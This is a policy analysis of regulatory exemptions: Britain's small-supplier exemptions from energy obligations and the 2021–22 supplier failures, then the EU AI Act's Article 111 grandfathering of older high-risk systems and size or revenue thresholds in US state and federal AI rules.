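The taper removes more than two-thirds of the cliff, but a supplier must still pay the full charge by the time it reaches 500,000 accounts. Within the taper, each extra account adds £36 a year to its costs, compared with £21 for a supplier outside that range. A company that can afford the £1.5 million step may still slow its growth because each new customer adds so much to its costs. A longer taper, for instance up to a million accounts, would reduce the cost of each extra account but leave more of the market partly exempt.

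Fast-growing suppliers kept a smaller advantage after the taper ended, because the government based each supplier's share on earlier customer numbers. ScottishPower estimated that the two duties cost a full participant £36.05 a year for each customer who bought both fuels. A supplier with over 500,000 customers that was growing by 20% a year paid £7.53 less per customer, a saving of about a fifth.

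### What exempt suppliers' customers did not pay

The rebate scheme had a fixed budget, so every pound that exempt suppliers did not contribute came from customers of the others. If *s* is the exempt share of the market, the charge on everyone else rises by:

Increase = s ÷ (1 − s)

If exempt suppliers have 7% of customers, the other 93% pay the whole cost, and their charge rises by 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 7.5%. A household that pays £40 a year would have paid £37.20 if every supplier had taken part. The exemption costs that household £2.80 a year and saves a customer of an exempt supplier £37.20, if the supplier passes on the whole saving.

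The increase grows faster than the exempt share. If exempt suppliers held 20% of the market, the increase would be 25%, and if they held 40%, it would be 67%. Newer suppliers had reached around 40% of the market by September 2021, but the biggest of them had passed the thresholds by then and were paying the charges.

In 2018, suppliers outside the rebate scheme served 6% of the market. If the same share was exempt from the insulation duty, the two exemptions together added about £2.40 a year to the £40 that other households paid. DECC's 2011 forecast was much lower, at less than 20 pence on a large supplier's dual-fuel bill, because it covered only one growing supplier, one programme and one year.

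### Which households lost

Poorer households had a reason to stay with a large supplier, because an exempt one did not have to give them the £140 rebate. Three small suppliers had volunteered to offer it by 2018. A pensioner who gave up the rebate to join an exempt company would be £104 worse off even if the company passed on the full £36 saving that ScottishPower estimated, unless its prices were also lower for other reasons.

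The government expected the first two cuts in the threshold to bring the rebate to about 30,000 more pensioners, as the scheme's coverage rose from 94% to 97% of the market. If the remaining exempt suppliers had a similar mix of customers, roughly another 30,000 pensioners would still have gone without it. Under the 2018 plan, the lower thresholds applied only to pensioners who received the rebate automatically. Low-income working-age households had to apply, and they still could not demand the rebate from a supplier with 160,000 accounts.

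The government acknowledged that a lower threshold would not increase the total number of households receiving help, because the budget was fixed. The £4.2 million for rebates to 30,000 extra pensioners had to come from rebates or other help for somebody else. The exemption had therefore mostly changed which poor households received the money. The number of recipients rose by 750,000 in 2022, when ministers cut the threshold again, but this was because they also increased the budget.

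Better-off customers of large suppliers lost too, since they paid the extra £2.40 or so and received no rebate. It is difficult to establish how many of them could have avoided it by switching. According to DECC, competition from small suppliers lowered the prices of online deals in 2009 and 2010, but offline deals stayed expensive. People who did not shop for energy online therefore missed most of the benefit. When Parliament legislated to cap standard tariffs in 2018, around 60% of the market was still on them. The yearly switching rate more than doubled between 2015 and 2019 but never exceeded about 25%.

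These figures describe how people shopped but don't cover their incomes. The closest evidence on income is that two suppliers told BEIS they would expect large companies to have a higher proportion of vulnerable customers. This is consistent with poorer households staying with large suppliers, but it does not show that they were less willing to switch, because the rebate gave them a reason to stay.

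### The failures of 2021 and 2022

The number of household suppliers peaked at 70 in mid-2018 and had fallen to 23 by May 2022. The National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* (2022) counted 29 failures from July 2021 onwards. Ofgem, the energy regulator, moved the 2.4 million customers of 28 of these companies to other suppliers without interrupting their gas or electricity. The other company, Bulb, had about 1.6 million customers. The government spent £0.9 billion in 2021–22 keeping it running under an administrator, and budgeted another £1.0 billion for the following year.

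Ofgem estimated in 2022 that the 28 supplier failures would cost £2.7 billion, or about £94 per energy customer. The largest part was £1.8 billion it had already approved for companies that took on the failed suppliers' customers. These companies had to buy energy at crisis prices and sell it for less because of a price cap. Ofgem expected to approve another £548 million of such claims. A further £296 million covered payments towards renewable electricity that the failed suppliers had not made. The total was uncertain, and a court case Ofgem was bringing could have reduced it by up to £0.5 billion.

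Ofgem spread the cost of the failures across all energy bills, so people who had never left a large supplier paid the same £94 as those who had had years of cheap deals. That charge was more than thirty times the £2.80 that an exempt share of 7% would add in a year. Customers of the failed companies also moved to more expensive tariffs, which the charity Citizens Advice estimated cost them an average of £30 a month extra for the rest of their original contracts.

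Some customers also risked losing the rebate, because a replacement supplier did not have to honour the failed supplier's promises under the Warm Home Discount. Replacement suppliers could choose to honour them, and BEIS had proposed keeping this voluntary. Of those who responded, 43% disagreed with the proposal and 35% agreed. Some of the suppliers' defenders argued that making it compulsory would discourage them from taking on a failed supplier's customers.

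### How much the exemptions contributed

The immediate cause of the failures was the wholesale price of gas, which was nearly six times as high in December 2021 as in February. Ofgem reset the price cap only every six months, so suppliers that had not bought energy in advance had to sell at a loss. The National Audit Office thought many suppliers would probably have failed even without the cap, because their finances were so weak.

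Ofgem's licensing rules explain much of that weakness. Before 2019, Ofgem did not examine applicants' finances in detail or require owners to commit their own money, and it had never formally refused a licence. It tightened its checks on new applicants in July 2019 but did not introduce stricter rules for existing suppliers until January 2021. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, said Ofgem had "allowed a market to develop that was vulnerable to large-scale shocks".

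Ofgem paid the consultancy Oxera to review its part in the failures. Oxera's *Review of Ofgem's regulation of the energy supply market* (2022) describes entry as a "free bet" because owners could keep the profits if prices stayed low and abandon the business at little cost if they rose. Some suppliers paid their running costs with money that customers had paid in advance, which worked only as long as new customers kept arriving. Others undercut their rivals by buying little energy ahead of time. One company, Green Supplier, had bought none of the energy it needed for the coming winter.

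In a short appendix, Oxera suggests that the exemptions "may have" let small suppliers undercut larger ones and so made the free bet more attractive. But it adds that large companies may have had offsetting advantages, such as cheaper borrowing. It does not measure either effect.

The exemptions were probably too small to decide which suppliers survived the winter of 2021. Ofgem's first £1.8 billion of approved claims covered 2.2 million customers, or about £820 each, while the exemptions were worth around £36 a year. The exemptions lowered small suppliers' costs, so their direct effect in the crisis was to help those companies stay in business. Any harm would have come earlier, if the exemptions had encouraged fragile companies to enter the market or helped them take customers from sounder ones.

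The sizes of the failed companies provide a partial check. Oxera lists twelve suppliers that failed during the crisis, and ten of them had fewer than 150,000 customers in July 2020. Some of these may still have been above the thresholds if Oxera counted a home that bought both gas and electricity as one customer. But Avro had about 519,000 customers, and together with Bulb it served roughly half of the four million people whose supplier failed. Both were far too large to be exempt by then, so the exemptions had at most helped them when they were smaller.

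A better test would compare the prices and finances of suppliers just below a threshold with those of suppliers just above it, but a market with at most 70 suppliers has few of either. The government also cut the thresholds between 2019 and 2021, just as it brought in the price cap and Ofgem tightened its licensing, which makes the effects harder to separate. The evidence supports blaming wholesale prices and lax licensing, but the contribution of the exemptions is unknown.

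### A new exemption from the duty to serve everyone

In August 2026 Ofgem proposed another exemption for small suppliers, from the Universal Service Obligation, which requires electricity suppliers to offer a contract to any household that asks for one. *Supporting innovation in the electricity retail market* (2026) proposes exempting suppliers with fewer than 50,000 household customers. Ofgem wants to attract specialists that help people with electric cars, batteries or heat pumps use power when it is cheap. Several million homes have such equipment, but only 835,000 customers are on tariffs designed for it.

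Specialist suppliers told Ofgem that having to be ready to supply everybody from the first day makes it hard to enter the market. Great Britain is also unusual in placing this duty on every supplier. Many comparable countries give it to designated companies, as Britain does for post and telecoms. Ofgem can already grant individual waivers, but it thinks a general threshold would be clearer and fairer to companies with the same problem.

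The exempt suppliers would still have to follow the price cap and the rules on financial strength, which Ofgem has tightened since the failures. But they could choose their customers and would have an incentive to avoid expensive ones. Suppose one household in five costs £100 a year more to serve than the rest. A supplier with an average mix has to charge every customer an extra £20 a year, while a specialist that accepts none of these households does not. If ten specialists each grew to just under 50,000 customers, they would serve less than 2% of the country's roughly 29 million energy customers, and the extra charge at other suppliers would rise from £20 to about £20.35. With seventy such specialists, as many suppliers as the market has ever had, it would be about £22.75.

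Ofgem therefore has good grounds for expecting a small effect on other suppliers' prices, although its threshold limits the size of each specialist but not how many there can be. The rebate scheme adds a further safeguard by dividing the cost of automatic rebates among suppliers according to market share, so a company with few poor customers pays money to companies with many. A specialist with more than 1,000 accounts could not escape that cost by turning poor households away. The duty to serve has no equivalent payment for other expensive customers. If Ofgem added one, specialists could still choose their customers but would gain less from avoiding expensive ones.

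Under the proposal, a supplier would have to accept all households once it reaches 50,000 customers. This duty would be hard to phase in, because a supplier either has to accept a household or does not. Ofgem plans instead to monitor growing suppliers, and may check whether they are ready before they reach the threshold. It also wants to count customers across all the licences held by one parent company, so that a group with two suppliers of 25,000 customers each would have to serve everyone. The draft licence condition does not yet include this rule and counts only the individual supplier's customers, but Ofgem says it may revise the wording. The draft would also let Ofgem change the 50,000 threshold by issuing a direction.

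A supplier would lose the exemption once it grew large enough, but the policy has no end date. Ofgem calls the exemption a "permanent and consistently available route" for specialists, but also a test that it will review after an initial period. A company that stayed at 40,000 customers could keep its exemption indefinitely. That might suit a specialist with a narrow market, but it weakens the argument that the company only needs time to become established.

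Citizens Advice has argued that exempting smaller suppliers could encourage innovation while wider protections stay in place. Tom Luff of Energy Systems Catapult, an energy innovation centre, welcomed the proposal and wants Ofgem to go further by matching each company's duties to the risks it creates. The consultation closed on 16 September 2026. Ofgem had tentatively planned a second, statutory consultation on the licence change for October. As of early December, there was no sign of that consultation or a final decision.

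## AI systems sold in the EU before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply

Great Britain exempts energy suppliers based on their size, but the European Union's AI Act exempts some AI systems based on when they reached the market, regardless of the seller's size. If a developer starts selling a program for ranking job applicants before 2 December 2027, private employers can keep using it without the safeguards the Act requires of later programs. The exemption has no end date, but it ends if somebody significantly changes the program's design.

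### What makes an AI system high-risk

The exemption is for "high-risk" systems, which face the strictest rules of any AI systems that companies may lawfully sell. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a lift or medical device, and EU law requires an independent check of that product. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if its developer intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing, migration, and access to services such as credit and public benefits. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

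Under the Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a developer can't avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes those uses.

The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. An employer, bank or public body that uses the system is called the deployer and has its own duties.

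### What Article 111 exempts

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. The amended Article 111 sets out how the Act treats systems sold before the high-risk rules apply.

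| System or model | On the market or in use before | Must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant design change |
| Either kind, if intended for public authorities | The same two dates | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Parts of the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and borders | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
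| General-purpose models, such as large language models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark the output) | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |

Only the first two groups can stay exempt indefinitely. For the others, the Act gives extra time.

Article 111 applies to every "operator", a term that includes deployers as well as developers. Read literally, it exempts them from the whole Act except its bans on certain practices. Those bans apply regardless of launch date, so an old app designed to create realistic intimate images of people without their consent has been illegal since 2 December 2026.

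The article refers to a single "date of application of Chapter III", although parts of that chapter apply from different dates, the earliest in August 2025. The amendment's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, support the reading in the table, which is that the cut-off date for each kind of high-risk system is the day its own rules begin to apply.

Some published accounts give other dates. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 still use the old cut-off date of 2 August 2026. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) gives 31 December 2030 as the deadline for public authorities, but that date applies to the large databases.

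### How the postponement enlarged the exemption

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules and also moved the cut-off date for the exemption.

| | Annex III uses | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Rules originally due | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Rules now due | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Original cut-off date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Cut-off date now | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
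| Extra time to qualify | 16 months | 24 months |

Lawmakers could have postponed the rules without enlarging the exemption. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* noted, before the final text appeared, that the exemption still referred to 2 August 2026. If lawmakers had kept that date, a hiring tool launched in March 2027 would have had nine months without high-risk duties before it had to comply. Under the final text, the tool can stay exempt as long as its design does not change significantly.

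The change is larger for AI in regulated products. Under the original Act, a system launched between August 2026 and August 2027 would have missed the cut-off date for the exemption and had to comply once the rules began. The Omnibus delayed the rules for these products by one year but gave companies two more years to qualify for the exemption.

### Copies sold after the cut-off date

A developer might sell the same hiring tool to one employer in 2027 and to another in 2029. Article 111 does not explain whether the later sale is exempt. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a developer that lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling others of the same "type and model" without certification, provided the design stays the same. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same interpretation of the final law.

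Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they cannot create an exemption that its articles rule out. EU product law normally treats each item as reaching the market separately, so someone would have grounds to challenge the 2029 sale. But a court would probably follow the recital, because Article 111 refers to systems rather than individual copies and the recital was written to settle this question.

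A system can easily qualify for the exemption. The Act counts software supplied free of charge in the course of business, so a developer could give its tool to one friendly customer in November 2027 and sell thousands of copies later. Whether a trial version would be enough is less clear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes how developers give selected customers private previews, and discusses when such testing becomes a market launch. CERRE is a think tank, and the series that includes this paper had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Developers usually want a preview to count as testing, because a launch brings duties, but in late 2027 some may prefer it to count as a launch so that they qualify for the exemption.

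### Which changes end the exemption

The Act does not define a "significant change" in design. A recital in the original 2024 text treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", and includes changes to a system's intended purpose. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that meets both of these conditions:

- The developer did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment.
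- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the developer assessed the system.

The clause works much like the rule that ends an old American power plant's exemption after a "major modification", but its definition of a substantial change fits exempt AI systems badly. The developer of a covered system can describe future retraining in its conformity assessment, and changes within those limits do not count as substantial. An exempt system has never had an assessment, so its developer has no description to rely on. It is also unclear how a change could affect compliance with requirements that the system never had to meet.

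A court or regulator would probably ask whether the change made the system riskier. According to CERRE's summary, EU product guidance treats a software update as maintenance if it does not affect compliance, and a change as substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems* advises companies to document a system's design before the cut-off date, which would help them prove later that little had changed.

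Older medical devices can stay on the EU market under transitional rules unless they change significantly, and official guidance gives examples of software changes that count as significant and ones that don't. CERRE suggests similar lists for AI. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

A system can also become riskier without any change to its own design. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital's ward alarm adjusts its sensitivity using a risk score from another company's software. When that company recalibrates the score, the alarm may work less well. If the alarm were exempt, it would probably stay exempt, because its own design would not have changed.

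### Two identical hiring tools

Suppose two companies build identical tools that rank applicants for shop jobs. One sells its tool to a retailer in November 2027, and the other in January 2028. The table shows how the Act would apply to each tool after changes like those CERRE discusses. The Act does not settle every case, so some outcomes are judgements.

| Event | Tool launched in November 2027 | Tool launched in January 2028 |
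|---|---|---|
| Launch | No conformity assessment | Assessment before sale |
| Security fix | Stays exempt | No new assessment |
| Sale of an unchanged copy in 2029 | Exempt under recital 39 | Already assessed |
| Retraining on the latest year of applications | Probably exempt if results stay similar | No new assessment if planned in the first one |
| New underlying AI model that changes accuracy significantly | Exemption probably ends | New assessment unless planned in the first one |
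| Use for promotions and video analysis | Exemption very likely ends | New assessment very likely |

Routine retraining is the hardest case because the tool may become less accurate for women or older applicants even when the new data is of the same kind as the old. The company that launched in January 2028 can set limits on such shifts in its conformity assessment and test each update against them. The company that launched in November 2027 has to judge for itself whether a shift is large enough to end its exemption, and it has a financial reason to decide that the shift is too small.

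In CERRE's example of a new use, the retailer's own staff reconfigure the tool to assess employees for promotion. They feed it performance reviews and attendance records, and add a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE considers these changes likely to count as a substantial modification. Because the retailer made them, it becomes the provider and must have the modified tool assessed. Other employers' unchanged copies should stay exempt.

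Article 111 exempts only systems that were already high-risk before the cut-off date. If a company builds a CV filter on a general-purpose chatbot in 2029, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must follow the high-risk rules, even if the chatbot has been on sale since 2026.

The exemption saves a developer more the longer it can keep its design unchanged. Suppose compliance costs €400,000 at the start and €100,000 a year afterwards. If the company that launched in November 2027 keeps the same design for five years and then retires the tool, it saves €900,000. If it replaces the underlying model after one year, it saves only about €100,000, because it then has to comply like its competitor.

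This gives the company a reason not to improve its tool. After the first year, replacing the model would add €800,000 in compliance costs over the remaining four years. The company will keep the old model unless the new one is worth more to it than those costs plus the ordinary cost of the upgrade. The delay harms applicants if the new model would treat them more fairly.

### The loophole argument and the replies

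Soares quotes several critics who spoke while lawmakers were negotiating the Omnibus. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless somebody substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that a large part of the high-risk systems launched before December 2027 would never have to comply.

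Lagodinsky and Vranken also expect companies to rush risky systems onto the market before the cut-off date. Kaplow's work on legal transitions predicts the same response. The incentive is strongest for systems that would be the most expensive to bring into compliance. But the cut-off date is still a year away, and the critics offered no evidence of a rush. A company that launches too early may also have to redesign its product, which could end the exemption.

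Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. A system that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others.

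The lack of standards is a good reason to postpone the rules for everyone, but it does not justify permanently exempting older systems, because the companies that have them can also follow the standards once they exist. Lawmakers could have required those systems to comply two years after the standards appeared.

Applying the rules to an existing system can be costly. Under the Act, if an outside body assesses a system and finds its training data unsuitable, the company must retrain the system before applying again. A small developer may also no longer have full records of how it chose its data. However, the Act requires general-purpose models launched before August 2025 to comply within two years, and older systems used by public authorities to comply by August 2030. If those public-sector systems can meet a deadline, it is hard to see why similar systems used by private employers could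 not.

Defenders of the exemption can also reply that few systems will stay exempt for long because AI developers update their products often. This is plausible for tools built on general-purpose models that developers regularly replace, but less so for a credit-scoring system that a bank leaves largely unchanged for years. The exemption could also outlast many updates if the Commission's guidelines classify most retraining and model replacements as routine.

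EU rules on personal data, consumer protection and product safety still apply to exempt systems, and countries can give workers stronger rights over their employers' use of AI. Article 111 is no defence for an employer that discriminates unlawfully. But these other laws do not require the developer to complete the Act's conformity assessment before selling its tool, so a rejected applicant may have to argue a discrimination case without the bias-testing records that the Act would have required.

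### Applicants, workers and claimants outside the Act

The people most exposed are those whom private organisations assess with older systems. They include job applicants whose CVs the software filters, warehouse workers whose tasks it allocates or whose performance it monitors, and people seeking loans, life insurance or health insurance. The Act does not require developers of these older systems to report how accurate the systems are for different groups or to design them for human oversight, and it sets no date for these protections to begin.

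People who deal with public authorities have to wait a fixed time for the rules to apply. An unchanged system that a welfare office uses to assess benefit claims must comply by 2 August 2030, up to 32 months after the rules begin for new systems. The same date applies to most systems that authorities use to examine asylum applications. It is less clear whether the deadline applies when a private contractor assesses claims for an authority. Annex III covers systems used "on behalf of" public authorities, but Article 111 sets the 2030 deadline only for systems intended for use "by" them.

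The exemption also affects deployers' duties. From 2 December 2027, some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. On a literal reading of Article 111, a deployer does not have to do this assessment for an exempt system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

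Two people applying for similar jobs in 2029 could therefore be assessed by the same software but have different protections. They might not know this, because Article 111 does not require employers to tell applicants that a tool is exempt. In St. Paul, by contrast, landlords must tell prospective tenants if a flat is not covered by the rent cap.

### Lighter duties for small and mid-sized firms

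The Act also gives smaller companies lighter duties, but it does not exempt them from the high-risk rules. The Omnibus extended some of this relief from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff, to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. Both groups must also stay below financial limits.

All SMEs can now use a simplified quality-management system, which was previously open only to the smallest firms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Omnibus also simplifies documentation for SMEs and small mid-caps. Both groups get priority access to the EU-level regulatory sandbox, a programme for testing AI systems under supervision.

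Small mid-caps also face lower maximum fines. For many breaches, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, the limit is now the lower of the two, as it already was for SMEs. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million.

These measures apply whether a company's system is old or new. A start-up that launches a hiring tool in 2028 has to meet the high-risk requirements, though with simpler paperwork, while a multinational that launched one in 2027 does not have to meet them at all. The European Union extended the relief to mid-caps partly so that companies would not face the rules for large enterprises as soon as they outgrew the SME limits. This phases in the rules as a company grows, whereas an exempt system that changes significantly has to meet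 all the requirements at once.

### Why the cut-off date favours incumbents

Article 111 is a form of grandfathering. It can help a new company that launches before the high-risk rules apply, but a company founded in 2028 has to comply with the full rules while competing against exempt products and, under recital 39, new copies of them.

Established companies probably also gain more from the extra 16 months, because they are more likely to have a product and a customer ready before the cut-off date. Start-ups often have to change their product as they learn what customers want, which could end their exemption early. However, the exemption applies to the system, not its developer, so an established company that launches a new hiring tool in 2028 has to comply.

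Buyers could reduce the incumbents' advantage. A cautious employer, particularly one that fears a discrimination case, may prefer a tool that has passed a conformity assessment. If enough employers do, compliance could help a newcomer sell its product. But an exempt product is likely to be cheaper, and the job applicants who would benefit most from the assessment don't choose the software.

The Act requires the Commission to report on how many companies enter the market and how many of them are SMEs. The first report is due by 2 August 2028, eight months after the Annex III rules begin and on the day the rules for regulated products take effect. That will be too early to measure how the exemption has affected competition.

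## Small-company exemptions and temporary waivers in American AI rules

The EU exempts AI systems that predate a cut-off date, but American lawmakers have mostly considered sparing newcomers through size thresholds or temporary waivers. A size threshold applies automatically, so using it costs a small firm almost nothing. A temporary waiver releases a firm from particular rules for a set period, but the firm must apply for it, which gives officials a chance to examine the product first.

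### Colorado's exemption for small employers

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. It put duties on the developers that make these systems and the deployers that use them.

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees, or the part-time equivalent, was exempt from three of those duties: running a risk-management programme, assessing the system's impact and describing its AI systems on its website. In return, it could use the system only for purposes the developer had disclosed, and could not train the system on its own data. If the developer had supplied a suitable impact assessment, the deployer had to make it available to consumers.

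These conditions were a sensible answer to the fixed-cost problem. If a thousand ten-person shops using the same hiring tool each commissioned a $20,000 impact assessment, they would spend $20 million, mostly on repeating the same work. If the developer did one assessment and shared it, the total would be $20,000. But the exemption still applied if the developer had never supplied an assessment, leaving the shop with nothing to show applicants.

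The exemption helped small companies that use AI but not those that sell it, such as a five-person start-up. A deployer had to stay below 50 employees for as long as it used the system, so hiring a fiftieth full-time employee would have brought all three duties at once. The exemption also had no rule for counting affiliated companies' employees together, so a large group might have qualified by hiring through a small subsidiary.

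### The replacement law has no size threshold

After businesses objected, Colorado postponed its AI Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a new version that Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the new version still exempts organisations with 40 or fewer employees, although it advises readers to check the threshold against the final bill. But the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) and the National Law Review report that the small-business exemption is gone.

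The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes the small-company exemption. It defines a deployer as any "person doing business in Colorado" that uses the covered technology, and it contains no employee threshold. From 1 January 2027, a ten-person employer that uses software to rank job applicants has the same duties as a large one.

The change is smaller than it sounds for that employer, as the table shows.

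| Protection for a job applicant | 2024 law, 10 employees | 2024 law, 500 employees | 2026 law, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the employer uses AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after a rejection | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Chance to correct wrong data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of a rejection | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
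| Employer's impact assessment | No | Yes | No |
| Employer's yearly check for discrimination | No | Yes | No |

Colorado ended the difference in duties at 50 employees, mainly by dropping requirements for large employers that small ones were already exempt from. Previously exempt employers must keep compliance records for three years, but their other duties are close to what they would have been under the old rules. Applicants to large employers are worse off because those employers no longer have to check for discrimination every year.

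The words "commercially reasonable" could make a company's size matter again. A ten-person firm might argue that it cannot afford to train somebody to review rejections properly. The law requires the state's attorney general to adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, and those rules could settle when that argument holds.

The new law also has a temporary concession for firms of every size, which expires on 1 January 2030. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the firm 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An inexperienced firm can therefore avoid a penalty for its first mistake by fixing it, but it must still comply with the law.

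Colorado may not start enforcing its new AI law when it takes effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 version, and the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a federal court ordered the attorney general not to pursue violations of the 2024 law or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. While that order lasts, every business in Colorado has a kind of temporary exemption with no fixed end date. The delay also means that the 50-employee exemption was never really tested.

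### Computing power and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A covered developer counts as "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

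| Developer | Operations used in training | Revenue last year, with affiliates | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a modest model | 10²⁴ | $10 million | None |
| Retailer with a modest model | 10²⁴ | $5 billion | None |
| Start-up with a very powerful model | 3 × 10²⁶ | $10 million | Publish basic facts about the model; report serious safety incidents |
| The same start-up after a technology giant buys it | 3 × 10²⁶ | $50 billion | The same, plus a published plan for managing catastrophic risks |

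The law applies only to developers that use enough computing power, and their revenue determines how much of it applies to them. A newcomer with a very powerful model gets lighter duties but no full exemption, and it loses the lighter treatment if a very large company buys it.

Because the rules use the previous year's revenue, fast-growing companies also get a short delay. A developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028. The delay gives it time to prepare, but it also means that a company with billions in revenue can have a start-up's duties for up to a year.

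New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of $100 million spent on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this with a $500 million revenue threshold like California's. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The case for measuring revenue

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that lawmakers should stop using training costs and computing power to separate small developers from large ones. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so gains if those companies escape regulation.

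Appenzeller and Perault's best argument about cost thresholds is that it is hard to say what any one model cost, because developers increasingly build on each other's models. If one company spends $40 million on a base model and another spends $10 million adapting it, the second company's model could count as a $10 million or a $50 million model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the last training run for one small model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek cost less than $1,000. Including all the related research by DeepSeek and Meta, whose model it adapted, would bring the figure closer to $1 billion. A $100 million threshold would therefore cover the model only if that research counted.

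SB 53 has some of the same difficulty. It counts the computation used to train an earlier model as well as the computation a developer uses to modify it, so the law could arguably cover a start-up that makes only small changes to someone else's very powerful model.

Appenzeller and Perault also object that computing thresholds go out of date as hardware improves. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed government approval for models with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two years later, that rule would have covered most commercial models. Improving hardware is a good reason to update a threshold, but cheaper training does not make a model less dangerous. A fixed threshold can also become too lenient, because better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same computation.

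Revenue is easier to measure, and a company with a lot of it can pay for lawyers and audits. But Appenzeller and Perault also claim that a revenue threshold regulates how companies use AI. This is unconvincing because a company's revenue is very weak evidence of what its AI can do or whom it affects. A retailer's revenue, for example, comes mostly from selling goods such as groceries or shoes.

A new company could raise $2 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and give it away. A threshold based only on revenue would exempt the company because it has no revenue. A capability threshold would cover it if, for example, the model could help an amateur break into a power company's network. But someone would have to test the model to find out whether the law applies, and testing is itself a fixed cost. Computing power is a cruder measure, but a developer can estimate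 it before training starts.

A test based on use avoids this problem for ordinary software. Colorado's 2026 law applies when an AI system affects the outcome of a decision about somebody's job, home or loan, whatever the system cost to build. A use-based test would work poorly for dangers that arise before anyone sells or uses the model, such as the theft of a model that criminals could use to attack computer networks.

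The level of a revenue threshold matters as much as the choice to use revenue as the measure. Appenzeller and Perault reasonably consider a Colorado proposal of $5 million too low, since a young company can have that much revenue and still be losing money. They are more comfortable with a Texas proposal of $100 billion. That is 200 times the threshold in SB 53, and a company with $99 billion in revenue does not need an exemption to survive.

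California's combination of a revenue test and a test of how powerful the model is works better than either test alone. Developers with lower revenue, which can handle less paperwork, have less to file, but every developer of a very powerful model must still report serious incidents.

### How a firm would get a waiver under the SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal regulatory sandbox for AI that would waive some rules for participating firms. Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a firm would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and name the regulations it wants waived or modified. It would have to describe the foreseeable risks, explain how it would reduce them, and show why the benefits outweigh them.

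| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| OSTP sends the application to the agencies responsible for the rules | 14 days |
| Each agency approves or refuses | 90 days, plus one 30-day extension |
| OSTP decides an appeal if an agency refuses | 60 days |
| OSTP gives a successful applicant a written agreement | 45 days |
| The waiver lasts | 2 years |
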